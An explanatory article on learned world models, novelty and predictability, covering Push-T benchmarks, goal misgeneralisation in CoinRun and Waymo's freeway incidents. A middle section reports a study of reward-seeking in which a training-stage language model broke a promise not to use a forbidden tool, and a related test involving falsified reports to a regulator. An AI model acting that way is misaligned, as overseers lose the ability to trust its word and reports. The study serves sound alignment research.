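# Predictable behaviour of AI systems in novel scenarios: what learned world models must get right

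## What is a learned world model, and what makes a scenario novel?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. An agent can use one to predict the results of possible actions before taking any of them. Researchers build world models for robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars, and Meta, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have all built large ones. These models learn from recorded experience, so their predictions are not guaranteed to hold in situations unlike those recorded. Researchers now also study what an agent will do in such situations and whether anyone can tell in advance.

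The idea of a world model is older than machine learning. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and use them to predict events. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. The term is now used so widely that the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, distinguish a narrow usage from a broad one. In the narrow usage, a world model is a learned function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. In the broad usage, it is any general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about what might happen. The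 narrow usage is more useful for questions about behaviour, because choosing an action requires predicting its consequences.

A learned model also differs from a hand-written simulator in its assumptions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model relies on assumptions about its data and how far they generalise. People rarely write those assumptions down.

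### One planning cycle in Push-T

Push-T is a small benchmark task from robotics. An agent, drawn as a blue dot, moves over a flat surface and has to push a T-shaped block until it matches a target position and angle. The agent cannot grip the block. The usual training set has 20,000 expert episodes, averaging 196 steps each.

A convenient specimen is LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained on this set. It has about 15 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and two parts. The first is the encoder:

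$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and $z_t$ is the latent state, the compact internal description into which the model compresses the image. In LeWM it is a list of 192 numbers. The second part is the predictor, which computes the next latent state from the current one and an action $a_t$:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t)$$

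The hat marks a prediction, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the adjustable weights of the two networks. (In Push-T the predictor actually receives the last three latent states, which helps because a single still image does not show how fast anything is moving.)

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the frame that actually came next. With this objective alone, the encoder could map every image to the same point, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding a second term that pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. This training uses no labels for the block's location or angle, but a small network trained on the 192 numbers can estimate the location with a correlation of 0.999 and the angle with a correlation of 0.990.

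A latent state differs from the physical state. Wang and colleagues describe it as a learned summary of history that is adequate for some questions but not others. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that affects which action is safe.

The third component is the planner, a search procedure that tries action sequences in the world model and keeps those with the best predicted outcome. The user supplies a goal as an image $o_g$, which the encoder turns into a latent state $z_g$. The cost of a plan of $H$ steps is the squared distance between where the model predicts the plan will end and where the user wants it to end:

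$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

To get $\hat{z}_H$, the model encodes the real image once and then feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. From the second step onward, the predictor takes its own output as input, so errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer.

LeWM searches with the cross-entropy method, which is common in recent work. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software platform for testing world models, counts at least five recent projects that each wrote their own version. In Push-T, the planner first draws 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Each sequence is five model steps long, and each model step bundles five consecutive actions, so a plan covers 25 steps of the environment. The predictor rolls out all 300 sequences and the planner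 computes their costs. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest costs, called the elites, and refits the Gaussian to their mean and variance. Then it draws 300 new sequences from the refitted distribution and repeats the procedure, up to 30 times. The mean of the final distribution is the plan. The agent carries it out, takes a new image and plans again. Control engineers call this loop of planning, acting and replanning model predictive control.

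A full search runs 9,000 rollouts and predicts 45,000 states, all from one encoding of the present scene, and LeWM completes it in under a second. With these settings, the agent executes all 25 steps of a plan before it observes the scene again. The standard Push-T test on the platform caps a trial at 50 steps, so the agent makes at most two plans per trial. Between observations, its behaviour depends entirely on what the model predicted. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and because it starts from random draws, two runs from the same image can produce different plans.

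### Families of world model, and two ways to use them

LeWM belongs to one of several families, which differ mainly in what the training objective forces the latent state to retain.

Recurrent latent models carry a latent state from step to step and update it as observations arrive. PlaNet took pixels as input and planned in this latent space, and the later Dreamer series learned behaviour from imagined latent trajectories. Dreamer models train by reconstructing images, so their latent states must hold enough information to reconstruct the scene, including parts irrelevant to the task.

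A second family of models predicts only in representation space, with no redrawing step. LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps a ready-made image encoder fixed and trains only the predictor. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) does something similar at a larger scale. It trains an encoder on video, freezes it, and then adds a 300-million-parameter predictor that learns from a small amount of robot data.

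MuZero and TD-MPC2 go further and keep only what helps predict reward and value. MuZero plans by tree search over internal states that may not contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen, and TD-MPC2 applies a related idea to continuous control. If a glass stood at the edge of the Push-T table and no reward depended on it, training would not require such a model to represent the glass.

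How an agent uses its world model matters as much as which family the model belongs to. An agent that plans, as in the Push-T cycle, uses the model to work out its actions afresh each time. Other agents, such as Dreamer, use imagined rollouts to train a policy, a network that maps states directly to actions. Once training ends, the policy acts without consulting the world model, although Wang and colleagues note that it can retain biases from the imagined experience. When a planner makes a mistake, an engineer can compare its predicted trajectory with what happened, but a policy trained in imagination need not produce such a trajectory when it acts.

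### What makes a scenario novel

A model's training distribution is the range of situations in its training data and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between this distribution and that of the situations the agent meets in use. A situation is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data or very rare in them. A change in how often familiar things occur can also be a novelty, according to *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020).

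A model with a frozen encoder has two training distributions, one for the encoder and one for the predictor. The encoder inside DINO-WM learned from well over 100 million images, while its Push-T predictor learned from the 20,000 expert episodes. A purple block may therefore fall within the encoder's training distribution but outside the predictor's.

Novelty is therefore relative to an agent. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, defines a situation as novel if it violates assumptions, stated or not, in an agent's model of the world (quoted in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, 2025). In an example from *NovelGym* (2024), mirroring the layout of a room creates a novel situation for an agent that navigates by an assumed floor plan, but may not for one that uses a laser rangefinder. The world can also change without affecting what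 the agent first observes. If someone makes the Push-T table stickier, for example, the first image looks like any other. Conversely, smearing the camera lens changes the image but not the world.

The mildest novelty is a change of appearance, such as a red block or a grey background. The mechanics of pushing stay the same and the old plan would still work, so the encoder is the part that may fail. A change of geometry, such as an L-shaped block or a larger agent, alters both the image and the mechanics, because a block of another shape turns differently under the same push. The *stable-worldmodel* platform lets an experimenter vary colour, size, shape, angle, position and velocity in Push-T one at a time, and Maes and colleagues found that planning success usually drops sharply under these changes.

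Changed physics is harder to spot because a slippery table or a heavier block looks the same as before. The first sign of the change is a block that ends up in the wrong place. Changes in the effects of the agent's own actions are also changes in physics. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) separates them from changes to objects. In these cases, the same command makes the agent move faster or push with more force than before.

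An untried action is one that the data do not contain, taken in an environment that has not changed. Experts push the block with a purpose, so their recordings probably include few wild swings that send it spinning. But a planner that begins with random action sequences will use the model to predict the results of such swings. This is one source of the false plans that planners can find.

New goals also leave the environment unchanged. *DINO-WM* shows plans in Push-T from one starting position to different goal images. Many tests use easier goals, taken from a frame 25 steps later in the same recording, so they are both reachable and familiar. A goal unlike anything in the recordings, such as the block wedged upside down in a corner, raises a further problem because the planner measures progress only by distance in latent space, and nobody has checked that this distance still corresponds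 to distance on the table for such goals.

The last kind of novelty is a variable that training never contained, such as a second pusher entering the scene or a magnet hidden under the table. A new colour is only a new value of something the model already had to represent, but the magnet is a new cause, and the latent state has no place for it. This distinction can blur, because friction that never varied in the training episodes is as absent from the data as the magnet, however ordinary it seems to a human observer. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) offers a finer scheme, which sorts changes from single objects, agents, actions and goals, through relations and events, up to whole environments. The advantage of the six kinds above is that each puts a different burden on the encoder, the predictor or the planner.

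### Interventions and uncertainty

Experimenters usually produce novelty by intervention, which means changing one part of an environment while leaving its other mechanisms as they were. An intervention can break a pattern that held throughout the data. Suppose the experts in Push-T always slowed down as the block neared its target, so that a slow agent in their recordings is a good sign that the block is almost in place. An experimenter then sets the agent's speed to slow at the start of an episode, when the block is far away. Pushing works as before, but slowness no longer indicates that the block is near its target. A model would still predict correctly if it had learned the mechanics of pushing, but not if it had relied on the agent's speed.

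The platform applies a change when the episode begins and holds it fixed, which helps Maes and colleagues attribute a failure to a lasting change in the environment rather than to noise in individual frames. An agent's own choices are also interventions. When a planner picks an action that no expert would have picked in that position, it separates the action from the circumstances that used to accompany it. The Shanghai team therefore require a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together.

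Predictions can also be uncertain because the world is random or because the predictor lacks knowledge. More throws of a fair die won't help anyone predict the next one, because each outcome is random. If a die is loaded and nobody has measured its bias, part of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and more throws reduce it. In Push-T, a block's motion may be uncertain because it jitters randomly on a rough surface. A surface that never appeared in training creates epistemic uncertainty, even if the block slides over it with perfect regularity. Only epistemic uncertainty is a sign of novelty. LeWM's predictor returns a single point for each step, with no estimate of either kind of uncertainty, so a rollout through unfamiliar states has the same form as one through states that were well covered in training.

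### Robust, predictable, safe

Robustness, predictability and safety are different properties of an AI system, though people often treat them as one. Robustness is how well performance holds up under a stated set of distribution shifts. Predictability is how well an observer can tell in advance what the system will do, whether or not it does well. Safety concerns the harm that results from the system's behaviour.

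Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the three separately in agents built on language models, using formulas that show how much the three differ. Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1, so an agent that succeeds one time in ten under all conditions gets a perfect score. Safety is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a constraint and the average severity when it does. The safety formula does not include success at the task.

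Their account of predictability is narrower than the everyday one, since it concerns whether a system's stated confidence matches its results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers how well any observer can anticipate outcomes such as success or safety. Its example is six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger who knows this can decide when to stay at home. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so passengers have no similar basis for deciding when to use them.

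Rabanser and colleagues take from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power the principle that a system with expected failures is preferable to one that fails rarely but without warning. This is persuasive where people can avoid the conditions that cause failures, but weaker where they cannot, or where the failures are predictable but catastrophic. A system can also be robust without being predictable. For example, a Push-T planner could reach the goal under every colour and lighting condition, yet approach the block from a different side on every run.

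A machine that stops whenever its inputs look unfamiliar is easy to predict for an observer who can recognise those inputs. It is not robust, because it does no work under a shift. Whether it is safe depends on where it stops. A Push-T agent that freezes harms nobody, but a car that freezes in traffic can endanger people. When a power failure darkened traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped where they were. Fortune (2025) reported that some halted in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen vehicles causing blockages in an earthquake, flood or fire.

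The real cars were more complicated than the imaginary machine. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the company as saying that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, that a car will occasionally request a confirmation check first, and that the fleet had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. By that count the cars were fairly robust to the outage, but a driver approaching one of those intersections could not tell whether the Waymo ahead would cross or stop.

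## Why is novelty a central safety problem?

Developers evaluate a system in situations they can collect or stage, but people then use it in other situations. The safety argument from novelty starts with this difference, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave it an influential early form. The paper sets aside superintelligence scenarios and focuses on accidents, meaning unintended harm that comes from poor design. It lists distribution shift as one of five research problems. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot had learned to clean in factories, it might use materials harsh enough to damage an office, and if it had never encountered pets, it might wash one with soap.

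### From an untested situation to an accident

The argument's first premise is that tests sample known situations. Suppose a situation $x$ occurs with frequency $p_0(x)$ in the data for training and testing and with frequency $p^*(x)$ in use, and let $\ell(x)$ be the system's average error there. A test measures the average error under $p_0$, but users experience the average under $p^*$. Statisticians can convert one into the other by reweighting the test cases:

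$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

If closed roads make up one test case in 1,000 but one case in ten in use, reweighting counts each closed road in the test 100 times. The estimate depends on very few cases, and Amodei and colleagues note that its variance can be very large or even infinite unless the distributions in testing and in use are close. If a situation never occurs in testing, there is nothing to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that the same input has the same correct answer before and after the shift. A stickier Push-T table breaks that assumption, because the same image and the same push lead to a different result.

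The next premise is that AI systems in use face situations they weren't tested on, which hardly anyone disputes. Amodei and colleagues describe an implicit contract behind most machine learning, under which users can count on good performance only if the situations in use have the same distribution as those in training. They call this condition "difficult to check and rare in practice".

Novelty is a central safety problem mainly because learned systems often fail in unfamiliar situations without giving any sign of it. In 2016 the evidence included speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which did badly on noisy ones yet often gave their wrong transcriptions high confidence scores. *World Models: The Safety Perspective* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes most existing world models as generalising poorly and degrading heavily in unseen environments.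 The Push-T results of Maes and colleagues fit this description. Planning success usually fell sharply when they changed a colour or a shape, and LeWM's predictor has no output that could warn of the fall.

Finally, an agent may act on its errors before a person can notice them. A doctor may still catch a classifier's wrong diagnosis, although Amodei and colleagues point out that a confident one might never reach a doctor. They imagine an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region. Engineers can add safety checks, but if a check is also a learned model, the same unfamiliar input can cause errors in both the check and the agent.

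### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new situation by losing its competence. For example, a Push-T agent that has only seen white backgrounds might jab at empty space when the background turns grey. An agent can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, for instance by pushing the block accurately to the wrong place. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

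Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They trained the agent, a network that maps the screen directly to actions, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

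A success rate can hide this kind of failure by making it look like a lack of skill. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that picked at random among rightward moves got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also found it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An observer who knew that the agent heads right could predict most of its route on a particular level, but could predict little from the success rate alone.

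Looking inside the agent could also have misled an observer. During training, a second network called the critic estimated how much reward each state would lead to. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An agent that sought the states the critic rated highest would therefore stop at the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right all 114 times it reached it.

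Sometimes the training data contain no right answer. In a maze version of the experiment, the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fitted the training rewards equally well, so the experimenters had to run the test to find out which the agent would make.

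The CoinRun agent had no world model, but the distinction also applies to agents that have one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal to its grasp of the reward. In a planning agent, the predictor supplies most of the capabilities and the cost function supplies the goal. Having a separate cost function makes the goal easier to inspect, but the goal can still be wrong. LeWM's goal is a small distance between latent states. If that distance depended heavily on the blue dot's position, the planner might move the dot to where the goal image shows it and leave the block untouched.

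Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one merely causes accidents. They understate how bad an accident can be when the agent controls a power grid. Goal misgeneralisation is probably harder to catch, though, because testers tend to take skilled, purposeful behaviour as a sign that training worked.

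### Two goals that ordinary training cannot tell apart

Langosco and colleagues could separate the two goals in CoinRun by moving the coin. The problem is harder with large language models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to score their outputs. A model may learn to do what its users and developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. Both produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

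In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, constructed a situation in which the grader's preference differs from another party's. They changed the model's beliefs by further training, because a capable model might disbelieve a supposed preference written into the prompt or recognise a test. They generated thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a fictional world where the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

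Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often behaviour $f$ appears in the copy that has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers its opposite. The basic measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the behaviour follows the grader. In early trials, the team found that a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. The documents therefore have to give graders and users opposing preferences.

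Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task. At a late stage of training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points. At an early stage the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model has a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, and, on average over 14 tests, in harmless matters of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. In the coding-style tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences grew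 during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The team tested the method by training three models, each to please a known party, and checking whether the gaps identified that party. On short programming tasks, they always did. On three of the four sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. A flaw in the documents would affect every stage, so how much the gap grows from one stage to the next is better evidence than its size at any one stage. But the evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

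In CoinRun, training on levels with the coin in different places removes the ambiguity about the goal. Højmark and colleagues argue that more variety may not remove it for a model that tracks its grader, because such a model can score well in any training situation it interprets correctly. Pursuing the intended goal and satisfying the grader lead to different behaviour when the grader is absent or mistaken, which is also when training is least able to correct the model.

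### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026, several Waymo robotaxis drove into active construction zones on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing signs that marked a ramp as closed. Waymo paused its freeway service. Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update in June, after more than a dozen incidents.

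The problem occurred again in the autumn. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Separately, a Waymo appeared to try to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and noted that these had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

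Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, though the order covers only California. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes and found no final fix in the company's filing as of 28 November.

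These events show that the software failed repeatedly in one kind of situation, and that the first round of corrections did not fix it. It is less certain whether the closures were out of distribution. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes Waymo as attributing the closed-lane problem to "unusual circumstances", which suggests they were rare. But the engineers had known about freeway roadworks since May at the latest, so the general type of situation was not new to them by November, even if each layout of cones and signs was new to the cars. Waymo also said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, but a few harmless entries cannot establish that driving into a work zone is safe.

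The ban reflects a regulator's judgement of the danger but does not explain the fault. The recall of every vehicle suggests that the fault lies in software the whole fleet shares. None of these accounts gives a technical cause, such as a faulty world model. The cars may have missed the cones, relied on an old map, misjudged what a closure means or planned badly around it. The case is therefore evidence about novelty in automated driving, but not about world models in particular.

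In its published safety analyses, however, Waymo has found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. This is good evidence that the cars are safer on average, although the analyses are the company's own. They don't measure the closure problem, because a car that enters a work zone without hurting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes.

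### Is average safety enough?

A good average safety record supports a serious case against treating novelty as a central safety problem. Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and driverless cars have 20. Failures in strange situations would have to cause more than 80 additional injury crashes before passengers were better off with human drivers. People also make mistakes in new situations, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledge with the examples of flying an aeroplane and looking after children for the first time. A company can also send a correction to every car it runs, whereas what a person learns from a mistake mostly stays with that person.

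Better data may also reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did far better when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, and this modest variety was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere, including positions it had never seen. On this view, a large enough training set leaves few situations that are new in any way that matters, and the premise about silent failure gradually stops being true.

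This case is convincing for many products, but it depends on someone varying the right thing. The 100,000 original CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, which was the one feature that mattered. The amount of variety needed also differs between tasks. In a maze where the agent was meant to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a growing region of the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Waymo knew after May what kind of situation to work on and still had not solved it by November.

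An average failure rate also doesn't show how many failures happen at once. In a fleet of 4,488 cars, each with a one in 1,000 chance of stalling in any given hour, about four or five would stall each hour if the stalls were independent, and other traffic would steer around them. If all the cars ran the same software and stalled only when a shared trigger occurred, in one hour out of every 1,000, the average would be the same, but all 4,488 would stop at once in that hour. Human drivers make plenty of mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at once. The dark traffic lights that stopped cars in San Francisco in December 2025 were a small example of a shared trigger.

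The argument from average safety is weakest when the harm is irreversible. Waymo could withdraw from freeways within days, and it can return once it has a fix. Regulators and engineers learned from failures that injured no one, and this trial and error is a large part of why average safety is a reasonable standard for robotaxis. Trial and error may not be possible with an agent that controls a regional power grid. Its operators would need evidence of how it handles unfamiliar emergencies before the first one happened, and good average performance on ordinary days would be weak evidence.

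## How is the robustness of latent world models tested, and how do they score?

Most evidence about how world models handle unfamiliar conditions comes from simulators, where failures do no damage and researchers can repeat a trial with one thing changed. They train a model on a fixed set of recordings, freeze its weights and let a planner use it to pursue a set of goals. Then they change one factor of the environment, such as the colour of a block, and run the trials again. The score is the percentage of trials in which the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps.

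Push-T goals usually come from later in the same recording as the start, so failures in the unaltered environment are not due to impossible tasks. A trial succeeds if the combined position error of the agent and the block is under 20 pixels and the block's angle is within about 20 degrees of the goal.

Researchers also use two measures that do not require a planner. One is prediction error, the same distance in latent space that training reduces. It takes little compute, but models with separate encoders have separate latent spaces, so their errors are not on the same scale. The other is a probe, a small network like the one that read the block's location from LeWM's latent state. A probe can show that the latent state contains the information, but not that the planner can use it. Planning success is the closest of these measures to behaviour, but it is the hardest to diagnose because the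 encoder, the predictor, the cost function and the search all affect it.

### Push-T on the stable-worldmodel platform

Maes and colleagues measured success rates on goals from expert recordings. LeWM reached 94%, DINO-WM 92%, and PLDM, which is similar to LeWM but has a more complicated training objective, 78%. A policy that imitates the experts without a world model reached 75%. Each score comes from 50 trials, so LeWM succeeded in one more trial than DINO-WM.

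The team then changed one factor at a time. In these results, the "anchor" is the green marker that shows the target position, and the "canvas" is the background.

| Factor changed | LeWM (%) | PLDM (%) | DINO-WM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Anchor colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Canvas colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Anchor size | 26 | 18 | 14 |
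| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Anchor angle | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Agent angle | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Anchor position | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

LeWM scores 50.8% with nothing changed, far below its headline 94%. According to the paper's appendix, this is because these trials take their starts and goals from recordings of an agent that acted at random, while the models learned from experts. The positions were therefore unfamiliar even without other changes, and that shift alone cut DINO-WM's score from 92% to 20%. The altered trials add a second shift, so the fair comparison for LeWM's 6% on a recoloured canvas is 50.8%.

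DINO-WM's robustness is also hard to judge because its normal success rate is already too low to fall much further. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate. By this ratio, DINO-WM scores 0.9 when the agent's colour changes, against 0.24 for LeWM, yet DINO-WM still fails in 82% of those trials.

There are three reasons for caution about individual rows. First, the LeWM and PLDM baselines probably come from a different set of trials than the altered scores. Every altered score is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 trials, but the 50.8% baseline is not. It equals 130 successes out of 256, the sample size of another experiment in the paper. Second, something besides the named factor may be lowering all the altered scores. The agent is a plain disc, so turning it should change neither the image nor the way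 it pushes, but LeWM scores only 14% in that row. Third, a model with a true success rate of 20% could easily score anything from 10% to 30% in 50 trials, so most of LeWM's altered rows cannot be ranked against one another.

A test of background colours is more convincing, because it compares altered conditions with each other. LeWM's success stayed high on green backgrounds and those close to the original white, but collapsed as the background moved towards strong red, blue or purple. The model had already seen green, because the anchor is green. Maes and colleagues suspect that LeWM relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task. They also scattered distracting squares over the image. A few squares had little effect on the models' success, but it fell quickly as the number grew.

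### Prediction error is a weak guide to a plan's success

Maes and colleagues found that higher prediction error was not a reliable sign that a plan would fail, for either LeWM or PLDM. They tested 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert recordings from the training set, expert recordings held back from training, recordings of random behaviour, and random recordings with colour, shape, size, background and other factors all varied. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but the errors of successful and failed trials largely overlapped, even under the strongest shift.

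The team concludes that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures more than the size of the prediction error does. The overlap supports this only in part, because it shows that the average error over a trajectory is a poor guide to success but does not identify what causes the failures.

Average prediction error can mislead because it counts every error equally, while a plan depends on only some of them. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows this by adding noise to a model's belief about one variable that affects which goal the agent pursues. In 240 episodes, the agent succeeded 197 times, walked into a hazard 35 times and ran out of time 8 times. The total prediction error did not reflect these differences in outcome.

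A model can also have a low error while almost ignoring the action. Most of a Push-T image stays the same between frames, so predicting little change is often nearly right. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that training scores predictions only for the recorded action, whereas a planner has to compare many actions from the same state. If a model predicts nearly the same future for all of them, the planner has little basis for choosing. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tested whether models ignored the action entirely by hiding or shuffling the actions in 512 short stretches of data. The one-step error rose every time, so those models did use the action, though perhaps not accurately enough to rank plans.

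Where researchers measure the error also matters. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) describes experiments with models similar to LeWM on Push-T and a navigation task. Across all runs, the rank correlation between prediction error on expert recordings and planning success was 0.024, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A second score, for rollout accuracy in the states that the planner's candidate actions lead to, had a correlation of 0.62 with success. One group of Push-T models that differed only in random seed had prediction errors within 8% of each other but success rates from 78% to 92%.

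In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. All of the predictors used the same frozen encoder, so their errors are comparable. The error over nine-step rollouts in unseen scenes fell predictably as training compute increased, and success in simulated kitchens rose as the error fell.

These findings are compatible. The compute used for the RoboJEPA models varied by a factor of more than 4,000, so their accuracy varied widely, and the more accurate models generally planned better. Models of the same size and training differ much less in accuracy, so other factors determine which of them pljust well. Even in RoboJEPA, the link between accuracy and planning depended on how the models were trained. With two-step training rollouts, smaller models often beat larger ones at reaching around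 an obstacle. When Zholus and colleagues lengthened the rollouts to ten steps and added sharper images, performance rose steadily with compute. Prediction error can therefore help an engineer choose between a small model and a much larger one, but it is a poor basis for trusting a particular plan.

### Frozen features and object slots

Performance drops less for some models than for others when the scene changes, and two studies from 2026 tried to find out why. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of latent state. Their own model divides the image into slots, lists of numbers that should each describe one object. In Push-T, the agent, the block and the target marker each get a slot. The model builds the slots from the features of DINOv3, a frozen image encoder. DINO-WM plans directly with frozen features from the older DINOv2, keeping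 a separate vector for each image patch. LeWM, whose encoder is not pretrained, summarises the whole image in one vector.

All three models used the search settings from Maes and colleagues' tests, with 50 goals and three random seeds. The variations included three new colours for each object and for the background, two new sizes, and three new shapes each for the agent and the block. With nothing changed, the slot model succeeded in 84.7% of Push-T trials. When objects changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour lowered the success rate of all three, LeWM's the most, and every model failed when the shapes changed.

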